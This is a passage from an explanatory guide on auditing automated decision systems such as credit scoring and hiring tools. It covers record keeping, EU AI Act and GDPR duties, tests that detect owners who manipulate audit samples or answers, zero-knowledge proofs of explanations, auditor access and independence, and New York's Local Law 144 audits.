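### What to keep

| Record | In Ms A's file | What goes wrong without it |
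|---|---|---|
| Input, as the model received it | Steady income 1, favoured postcode 0 | Her details may have changed, so nobody can repeat the calculation |
| Output | 70 | The auditor has nothing to compare a re-run with |
| Model version | The formula in force that day | The re-run may test a later model |
| Threshold | 75 | The score does not determine a decision |
| Human changes | None, or who changed what and why | A reviewer's decision may pass for the model's |
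| Explanation settings | Method, reference data, sample size, random seed | The owner can produce a different explanation later |

A version number is of little use if the owner has deleted that version. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers to the EU's logging rules, recommends logging each output with its context, giving every training and reference dataset a unique identifier, and giving each training run an identifier that lets engineers reconstruct how they made the model.

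Human changes are probably the easiest item to record badly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It says they should instead name the reviewer and record the reviewer's authority to decide, what triggers a review, and what happened.

### Re-running an archived case

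1. The auditor draws the cases, at random from all past decisions, and adds the disputed one. If 59 random cases all reproduce, she can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the archive would.
2. The owner loads the archived model. The auditor computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with the code in the log.
3. She submits the stored input and compares the raw scores. Comparing only the decisions is a weaker check, since 40 and 70 are both refusals.
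4. She applies the archived threshold and any human changes, then compares the result with the notice the applicant received.
5. She repeats the explanation with its stored settings.

Differences in the last decimal places may come from new hardware or software. Larger ones need an explanation from the owner.

A perfect match between the model and the archive does not show that either is genuine, because the owner could have written both after the complaint arrived. The auditor needs evidence that the owner could not have changed since, such as refusal letters held by applicants or a digital fingerprint of the model and records filed with a regulator when the decisions were made.

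### Language models that answer differently each time

If a language model made the decision, the log must also include the prompt, the retrieved documents, the randomness settings and the complete output. A re-run may still give a different answer, so the stored output is the only evidence of what the model originally produced.

The auditor can still compare rates, but she has to choose the cases carefully. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of approving each application in a batch. If she re-runs only the ones it refused, it will approve about 60% of them, and she may wrongly conclude that the owner has changed the model. If she draws cases at random from all decisions, an unchanged system should approve about as many as it did the first time. Repeating each case many times also shows how consistently the system decides it. If a refused applicant's file is approved in 60 of 100 re-runs,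 her refusal may have been largely a matter of chance, which is itself grounds for complaint.

### The AI Act's logging duties

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit models, so a lender could keep logs without recording its threshold and argue that it had complied.

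According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial services law requires. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces a matching duty for developers.

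Disputes can last much longer than six months. The Finnish tribunal ruled on Svea Ekonomi's 2015 refusal in 2018, and a lender that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the evidence long before then. The condition about control also matters, because a bank that buys a score from a supplier may never hold the supplier's logs.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By October only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. In May the European standards bodies circulated a draft of the logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. Its contents list covers which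 events to log, how to store them and how to protect the logs, so it may eventually fill some of the gaps in the law. Until then, an auditor who wants these records should ask for them by name.

### Checking a sample against the full records

An owner may show an auditor something other than what its users get, either by answering her queries differently or by giving her an unrepresentative sample of its records. The difference may be unintentional. Researchers who worked with Facebook data have found errors in what the company gave them, and in one study the algorithm changed during the research. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) cites a deliberate case, the Volkswagen cars that recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it.

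One paper considers an auditor who receives only a sample of the owner's data and a supervisory authority that can see all of it. The authority can test whether the sample is representative by drawing many random samples of the same size from the full records and measuring how far each one differs from the whole. It rejects the owner's sample if that sample is further from the whole than 95% of the random ones are.

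Suppose the lender's full archive shows approval rates of 30% for one group and 20% for the other, but the 400 cases it submits, 200 from each group, show 25% for both. Only about 2% of random samples of this size would differ from the true gap by 10 percentage points or more, so the authority would reject the sample.

Lafargue and colleagues use several measures because each can miss some differences. One compares how often each combination of characteristics occurs. Another, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much one set of records would have to change to match the other. The researchers tested the checks on seven datasets against a simulated owner who knew which tests the authority would run. On income data with a true impact ratio of 0.30, the highest ratio that escaped detection was 0.54 when the sample held a tenth of the records and 0.42 when it held a fifth. On bank fraud data,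 where only about 1% of cases are positive, a true ratio of 0.35 could pass as 1 with the smaller sample and as 0.80 with the larger one.

The tests therefore reduce the problem but do not remove it, and they are weakest where the outcome is rare, as it may be when an agency flags benefit claims. Lafargue and colleagues recommend using large samples, running several tests at once and, wherever possible, letting the auditor pick the sample. An authority that holds the full archive could also measure the approval gap directly from it, so the tests are more useful when an auditor has to read files by hand or may see only some of them. They assume that the full archive is genuine, so they do not replace the refusal letters.

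### Ten altered answers

An auditor who submits her own cases still relies on the owner for the answers. Suppose she sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from each group. The lender's real system would approve 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, a gap of 0.10, and the regulator's limit is 0.05. If the lender reports ten of group 2's refusals as approvals, that group's rate rises to 25%, the gap falls to 0.05, and the lender passes.

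Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove that the number of altered answers must be at least

(true gap − limit) × size of the smaller group

which here is 0.05 × 200 = 10, or 2.5% of the answers. Small groups make the audit even more fragile. If group 2 supplied only 40 of the 400 applications, two altered answers would be enough.

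The auditor can protect herself by including cases to which she already knows the system's real answer, perhaps because she submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the owner alters a share m/n of its answers, and a known case has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance that at least one of k known cases exposes the owner is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With 30 known cases and an owner who recognises none of them, the chance is 1 − 0.975³⁰, or about 53%. She would need 119 known cases for a 95% chance. If the owner recognises them all, q is zero and the known cases are useless. This is a real danger when they come from past applicants whose files the owner still holds.

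### A private set of labelled cases

An auditor often cannot find out how the system answers ordinary users but knows what the right answers would be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of content moderation, where the auditor might have posts that any sound filter should let through. She compares the owner's answers with her labels and counts the disagreements. Even a model that has not been manipulated makes mistakes, so she suspects manipulation only when the disagreements exceed the number she has allowed for.

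The labels have to stay secret from the owner. A set of answers is plausible if it stays within the permitted number of disagreements with the labels, and fair if it meets the fairness rule. Some sets must be both, or the auditor would know before starting that no plausible system could pass. An owner who knows the labels can work out which sets these are and submit one of them, appearing fair and honest whatever its system does for real users. An audit that relies on a public dataset is therefore open to manipulation, however large the dataset is.

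Secrecy helps, but how much depends on the auditor's labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting manipulation, assuming that every plausible model is equally likely. That chance depends on how far the labels are from meeting the fairness rule, relative to how much disagreement the auditor permits. If her labels already give both groups equal rates, she has no chance of detecting the manipulation, because an owner who equalises its answers only brings them closer to her labels. If the labels are as far from the rule as her tolerance allows, detection is certain.

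In experiments on US employment records and photographs of celebrities, simulated owners could disguise gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set the permitted disagreement at the error rate of the best model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000. When the task was to detect smiling, the gap an owner could hide shrank to zero. In the other three settings shown, owners could still hide some of the gap even in the largest audits.

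Good models make few mistakes about smiles, so the auditor can be strict. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so a lender's auditor would have to tolerate many more disagreements between the model's answers and the right ones. If she can get decisions the system is known to have made, they are a better check than known right answers. When a system always gives the same answer to the same input, a single contradiction between a known decision and the audit shows that the audit's answers came from something else.

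### Hiding the audit among other cases

The ten altered answers work because the lender knows which 400 cases count. In the protocol Godinot and colleagues propose, the owner and the auditor first agree on a much larger set of cases. The owner answers all of them, and the auditor then retrieves the answers to a random sample without revealing which ones she chose.

The retrieval step uses simple arithmetic. Suppose the owner's answers to four cases are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. She sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0. The owner multiplies each answer by the matching number and adds up the results: 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is the third answer. The auditor encrypts her list with a method that still allows this arithmetic, so the owner calculates an encrypted result that only she can read. Cryptographers call this private information retrieval. In the version that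 Godinot and colleagues use, the owner must also fix its answers beforehand, and the auditor can verify that it has not changed them. With a 128 KiB database, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took about a millisecond after the initial setup.

The paper's main theorem concerns an owner who wants to pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It is enough for that owner to alter

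(true gap − limit + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the hidden sample and N its size in the large set. The square root is a safety margin, which the owner needs because it cannot predict which cases the auditor will draw. The theorem gives a number that is sufficient, so a clever owner might manage with fewer.

Suppose the large set has 2,000 applications, half from each group, and the auditor retrieves 400. To bring the gap across the whole set down to 0.05, the lender must alter 50 answers. That is five times as many as before but still 2.5% of the total, so known cases are no more likely to expose the alteration. However, the lender now passes only about half the time, because the gap in a random sample is roughly as likely to be above the limit as below it. For a 95% chance of passing, the theorem's margin would be 0.21, which is larger than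 the limit, so no alteration can meet the theorem's condition. The lender's safest course is to erase the gap completely by altering 100 answers. It would then pass roughly 80% of the time, but 30 known cases that it didn't recognise would have a 79% chance of exposing the alteration.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for models trained on real datasets, with an owner who wants to hide half of its gap and fails to recognise 80% of the known cases. The auditor has 50 of them:

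| Data and groups compared | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden queries | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The figures for hidden queries apply to an owner who erases the whole gap. An owner who risked a smaller change would be less likely to be caught than the last column suggests. The hate speech result is poor under either kind of audit because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases.

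The owner still knows the large set and that it is for an audit, so it can adjust its answers to every case in it. Passing also means little if those cases do not resemble the owner's real business. Godinot and colleagues describe a recent example of a company that could see an investigator's queries. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the results. The regulators could have made that harder by hiding a few searches among thousands, but this would not have shown them how many scams Meta's users were seeing.

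### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Before anyone disputes a decision, an owner can also bind itself to a model with a commitment, the digital equivalent of leaving a document with someone else in a sealed envelope. The invented lender would combine its formula and threshold (40, 30, 20 and 75) with a long secret random number, compute a fingerprint of the whole and publish the fingerprint. When an auditor later asks for the formula, the lender gives her all of these numbers, and she recomputes the fingerprint to check that it matches the published one.

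A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents. The lender adds the random number because, without it, a rival could compute fingerprints for every likely set of points until one matched. A commitment also has to be binding, meaning that the lender cannot find different contents with the same fingerprint. If the lender cuts the postcode bonus from 20 to 4 after Ms A complains, the new formula will not match the original fingerprint.

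Many owners refuse to open the envelope because that would disclose the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets them prove something about its contents while keeping it shut. For example, suppose a colour-blind friend doubts that two balls, one red and one green, are different. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anyone who sees the colours can tell him every time whether he swapped them, but someone who is bluffing will guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

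A lender can do the same for a calculation. Ms A knows the lender's published fingerprint, her own details and her refusal, but the lender keeps the formula, the threshold and the random number secret. It proves that it knows a formula, threshold and random number that produce the fingerprint, and that this formula gives her a score below that threshold. An honest lender can always produce a proof that passes, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Ms A learns nothing about the formula except that the statement is true. Modern versions replace the repeated rounds with one short file that she can check on her own.

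### ExpProof

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to explanations. It responds directly to Bordt and colleagues' criticism, and two of its authors also wrote *XAudit*. The owner commits to its model's weights once. For each decision, it then sends the customer the outcome, a LIME explanation and a proof. The proof shows that the owner used the committed model for both the outcome and the explanation, and computed the explanation with the agreed procedure and settings.

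LIME draws random cases around the applicant, so an owner could repeat the draw until it got a result it liked. ExpProof prevents this by having the owner commit to one random number in advance and the customer supply another. The sum of the two numbers determines the draw, so neither side can steer it. The proof also checks the finished formula against a mathematical limit on how good any formula could be, which takes much less work than repeating the search for the best-fitting one.

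The researchers tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, drawing 300 cases for each explanation. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, although the software did not deliberately split the work between them. Each proof was about 13 KB and took 0.12 seconds to check. Producing a proof took nearly five minutes for a variant that first looks for the nearest case with a different decision. Rounding the weights to make the proofs possible reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

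These computing demands are modest for one disputed refusal, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units, with well under a thousand weights, while a large language model has billions. Even with networks this small, 10,000 refusals would take the server about ten days.

A correctly computed explanation can still be misleading. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an owner may have trained the model so that its explanations look innocent while its decisions are biased. The proof would still pass, because the explanation does come from that model. Ruling this out would require a further proof of how the owner trained the model.

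An explanation from an honestly trained model is also only one of several defensible ones. If the lender had committed in advance to comparing refused applicants with their neighbours, a proof of the same kind for SHAP could certify that Ms A's postcode contributed nothing. ExpProof lets a customer confirm, without seeing the model, that the owner ran its chosen method properly. This is useful when owners keep their models secret, but it does not answer Bordt and colleagues' objection to the owner's choice of method.

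Proofs about decisions would probably be more useful to an auditor than proofs about explanations. If every applicant's decision and every answer to the auditor came with a proof tied to the same published fingerprint, the lender could not use one model for its customers and another for the audit. The auditor could then change Ms A's postcode, resubmit her application and know that the new answer came from the model that had refused her.

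## Appointing the auditor and obtaining access

An auditor can resubmit Ms A's application only if the lender lets the auditor use the model, and can compare past outcomes only if someone provides the records. Someone also has to choose the auditor, pay her and decide whether to publish her report. These arrangements, made before testing begins, limit what the audit can prove.

### Query, inside and documentation access

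Query access is permission to submit inputs and see the outputs. Inside access lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and internal computations, and documentation access lets her see training data, code, records and the owner's internal tests. The technical literature calls them black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which techniques each one permits. Applied to the tests in a review like Ms A's, the division looks like this:

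| Access | Tests it permits | What the auditor could learn about Ms A's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Swapping facts, checking stated reasons, measuring approval rates on invented applicants | A favoured postcode would have won her the loan |
| Inside | Reading the formula, recalculating gradients and attention weights, checking the model's fingerprint | The formula awards 20 points for postcode |
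| Documentation | Comparing past outcomes, checking reference data, tracing where a rule came from | How many others the rule refused, and why the lender adopted it |

More access to a system's internals does not make up for missing documents. An auditor who has the complete formula still cannot tell how many people it rejected last year. Some tests need both access to the model and the owner's documents. For example, to recalculate a SHAP value, the auditor needs query access to the model and the reference data from the owner's files.

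An auditor can also be given an intermediate level of access, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box access. For example, a language model that answers "refuse" may have assigned that word a probability of 51% or 99%. An auditor who can see the probability needs only one query to learn it, while estimating it from the answers alone might take dozens of runs.

### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone cannot support a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor's findings depend on her guesses about which ones matter. Suppose only one pair of applicants in 100,000 would get different decisions because of their sex. She would need to test about 300,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. With access to a readable model, she might immediately see a rule that causes the difference.

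An auditor who can only query a system cannot test its parts separately. If a fraud filter sits between a lender's formula and its decisions, she can't tell from a refusal alone which of the two turned the applicant down. When she does find a fault, queries reveal little about its cause or how to repair it.

Inside access can provide evidence that something is absent, which queries rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which it did not, while one with inside access can check whether the user's politics can be recovered from the model's internal state. If not, the model is much less likely to be adapting to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. The methods also examine whether a model represents a fact, not whether it uses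 that fact in a decision.

According to Cen and Alur, the least useful kinds of access are those that don't show what the finished model does, such as the training data, a description of the training process, or the model's structure without its parameters. Each of these can still reveal a problem. Around 2017, for instance, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which ended up promoting angry and misleading material. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it. But the same data or process can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor needs access to the trained model to learn how it behaves. The weakest form of that access is the right to submit queries.

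Cen and Alur treat query access as the minimum. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to inspecting every component as well. The auditor can repeat a crash test on different models and doesn't need to redesign it whenever the owner changes the machinery. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, partly because an audit tailored to every system's inner workings would be hard to carry out on a large scale.

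The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that query access is not always sufficient, since auditors cannot use it to learn what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully. They also concede to Casper and colleagues that other methods may be better at showing how to correct a fault. Casper and colleagues call inside and documentation access "necessary but not sufficient", since an auditor with excellent access can still have poor incentives. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, which would take almost no effort and prevent much misunderstanding.

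The remaining difference depends largely on what the audit is meant to find out. Casper and colleagues are often concerned with rare, dangerous failures in large general-purpose models, which a few thousand harmless answers do little to rule out. Cen and Alur's main case is New York's hiring law, which concerns selection rates. An auditor who has realistic applicants can estimate a rate by querying the model, and access to its parameters would add little. For a dispute about one refusal, the archived input and model version are usually more useful than either query access or the parameters.

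Cen and Alur overstate one advantage of such audits when they write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the owner answers from the system it really uses, and the invented lender passed its audit by altering ten answers. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work.

### Protecting the owner's secrets

Owners resist wider access because they fear losing trade secrets or exposing personal data. Query access, often presented as the safe compromise, can also reveal a simple model completely. If the invented lender returned scores, three queries would reveal its whole formula: an applicant with neither advantage scores 40, one with only steady income 70, and one with only the favoured postcode 60. A large model is much harder to copy this way, but its owner still has to consider what each answer discloses.

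Casper and colleagues describe three sorts of safeguard. The first is remote computation, in which the model stays on the owner's servers and the auditor sends in the analysis she wants run. In one version, she develops her test on a mock model and mock data, and the owner then runs it on the real ones. Ms A's auditor could write a program that swaps every applicant's postcode and counts the changed decisions, without seeing a real application. She would have to trust the owner to run it faithfully, so she should also use the checks on records and answers described earlier.

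Such a system is hard to design. A small subset of a model's parameters may be harmless to share, while certain internal measurements could let someone reconstruct the rest. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the owner can object to a particular request and someone else decides, which would keep the owner from judging its own secrecy claims.

A supervised site is simpler. The auditor can examine the model freely on the owner's premises, using machines from which she cannot copy it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, so the method can work even when the secrets are more sensitive than a credit formula. It costs more, however, and because the auditor depends on the owner for her desk and computer, she should keep her own record of what she requested and received.

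The third safeguard is a legal duty of confidentiality, as in financial auditing, where contracts restrict what auditors may disclose and regulators can punish breaches. Casper and colleagues point out that an AI company's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. A confidentiality clause should cover the owner's parameters and personal data but not the auditor's conclusions, so that the owner can't use it to suppress an unfavourable result.

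### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation they examine, from outside auditors it hires and auditors who have no contract with it, such as regulators, journalists and charities. An internal auditor can usually see the most and act the earliest, but she reports to people whose work she is judging. A journalist has no obligations to the organisation but may have to work without its knowledge, which often leaves her with very little access.

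An auditor hired by the system's owner may get good access by contract, but the owner chose her, agreed the scope of her work and can choose someone else next year. She can please the owner without falsifying anything, by accepting a narrow definition of the system or by using the data she is offered without asking what is missing. An owner can also approach several firms and appoint the one with the most convenient method.

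Financial auditing offers some remedies. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts auditors' conflicts of interest, and a public board sets standards for audit firms and oversees them. For automated decisions, a regulator, rather than the owner, could choose the auditor from an approved list and bill the owner for the audit. Publishing the report also helps, provided that it gives the method and states which data were missing, as well as giving the result. Other people can then find mistakes that neither the auditor nor the owner had reason to look for.

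The terms of appointment should specify who picks the cases, which records and versions the owner must supply, what the auditor may publish, and what happens if the owner refuses a request. The auditor's fee should not depend on the result. The report should list anything the auditor requested but never received.

### What New York's auditors see

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit but leaves most of these terms open. Employers must engage an independent auditor and publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day.

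New York City's rules on auditor independence, as quoted in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, disqualify anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, so the auditor is under commercial pressure to keep a client.

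The auditor doesn't have to examine the model. The law requires selection or scoring rates for each sex and racial group, and the impact ratios between them, which she can calculate from a spreadsheet of past results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every such audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the rest used.

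Some of the test data had no visible connection with real hiring, so it could not show how the tool treats real candidates. One audit generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data that produced equal selection rates for every group.

The law lets auditors pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, even though each may set its own cut-off score. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted reports with identical results and no explanation. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of these reports, and all but one concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling may well account for the identical results, but a rejected applicant who read the employer's audit could not have known whether it described that employer.

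### The applicants missing from the figures

In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left them out. In several, the people left out far outnumbered those included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

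s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If they were all Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 40 / 200 = 20%, if the tool rejected them all, to 140 / 200 = 70%, if it selected them all. With the white rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 1.4.

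Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. These wide ranges show that many of the published ratios cannot support the reassurance that vendors and employers drew from them. One vendor, for example, wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. The ranges are not evidence of discrimination, and the researchers do not claim that the missing applicants all belong to one group.

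In 53% of the audits, at least one reported impact ratio was below 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

### Who complied, and who checked

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer makes the first judgment about whether a tool meets this test. Wright and colleagues had earlier called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

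This also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. An employer with worse results could have stopped using its tool or decided that the law did not cover it, so the published audits are probably not a fair sample.

The city did little to fill the gap. DCWP told the City Council that it had not received many complaints and would take an "education-first approach". The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a critical report in December 2025. The department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). This low number is weak evidence that employers were behaving well, because the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline and found that 75% of their calls never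 reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the quality of the audit. DLA Piper reports that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews used much the same published material, so the difference in findings came mainly from how thoroughly each was done.

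DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm is DCI Consulting Group, report that DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully the violations the Comptroller had identified.

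The department has since changed. The law firm WilmerHale's November warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A bill introduced in May would create a city office with an online portal for complaints about AI, according to Hoodline, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A better-staffed regulator could correct the poor enforcement, but the audits would be no more informative while the law requires only ratios.

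### Upstart's monitor

A voluntary arrangement at the American lending company Upstart went much further. Upstart's model considered applicants' education as well as their credit records. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay more for a loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. The company, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed to appoint a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

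Upstart's critics helped choose the monitor, which made its findings more credible than if the company had chosen alone. The monitor also used information about the model and its applicants that no outsider could have obtained by sending in test applications. It found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants.

The monitor then asked whether Upstart could have used a different model that discriminated less and still served its business. Answering that question requires building alternative models from the training data and comparing them, because queries reveal only how the existing model behaves. The monitor found alternatives with smaller disparities but somewhat lower measured accuracy. It thought that a small loss, within the uncertainty of the accuracy measure, need not rule out a fairer model. Upstart did not accept that such a model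 was a workable substitute. The final report, in March 2024, recorded the impasse.

The disagreement was about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up, so more access would not have resolved it. The parties could have agreed on that figure before the monitor began. The monitor could not impose its view because its authority came from an agreement, not a regulator's powers.

### Journalists and two Dutch welfare models

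Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate for possible fraud or error. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model, its code and its training data, and published their findings in 2023. The model used 315 facts about each person and was trained on 12,707 past investigations.

Because the reporters had the model itself, they could run counterfactual tests on invented people, and they found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the risk score. They learned from the documents that some inputs recorded caseworkers' subjective impressions of the people they had interviewed, which they could not have discovered by querying the model.

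The training data also limited what the reporters could prove. It described people the city had already chosen to investigate, so they could not tell from it how often everyone else broke the rules. They could establish that the model rated certain groups as riskier, but not how often it would have been wrong about each group among all recipients.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with a model called Smart Check, which used 15 inputs and left out sex and nationality. The city gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw several versions of the model and data on its results, and they described the experiment in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the disparity shrank. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023,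 the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

An auditor who had received only the corrected version and its test results might well have approved it. The reporters could follow the bias from one version to the next because they also had the earlier models and the live trial results. Amsterdam's openness exposed it to criticism that a more secretive city would have avoided, which is a good reason not to leave such disclosure to the owner's goodwill.

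### Audits and inspections under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform must pay for the audit and give the auditor access to its data and premises. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars fees that depend on the result and restricts the other services an auditor may sell to the same company. Cen and Alur note that nobody may audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and that a company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. The platform must also publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

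The Act separately requires platforms to give researchers data for studying risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, if a national authority approves their project. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the authority to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the authority decides. This procedure is close to the one Casper and colleagues recommend for disputes over access.

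None of this helps Ms A, because her lender isn't an online platform. The AI Act covers credit scoring, but it generally lets the developers of such systems assess their own compliance before putting them on the market. The outside check comes from market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act. For a bank, the authority will usually be its financial supervisor.

As adopted in 2024, the Act entitles these authorities to the developer's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, including by remote access where appropriate. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. This order of access protects trade secrets, but it also means that an inspector first learns about the system from documents the developer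 wrote. Before relying on them, she should run her own cases through the system the lender actually uses, which may differ from the one documented.

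## Establishing what the owner must explain by law

Most people who lose out in an automated decision never meet an inspector or auditor, but they can often get a statement from the owner because several laws require one. These laws differ in who must explain, to whom and in how much detail, and they rarely require anyone to check that the explanation is true. An auditor needs to know which law applies, because that determines whether a vague sentence in Ms A's file breaks the law or is merely unhelpful.

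### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Owners may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the owner relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put forward their view and contest the decision.

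The right to an explanation comes from Article 15, which lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. After an automated decision of this kind, the answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved". The owner normally has a month to reply.

The word "solely" may give owners a way to avoid the rule. A lender can have an employee confirm each refusal and argue that a person made the decision. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, token involvement does not count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome. An auditor can check the records for signs of token review. If an employee would independently disagree with the model in 2% of cases, the chance that she would confirm 200 refusals in a row is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%. The lender should have to explain such a run, although it does not prove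 that she never read the files.

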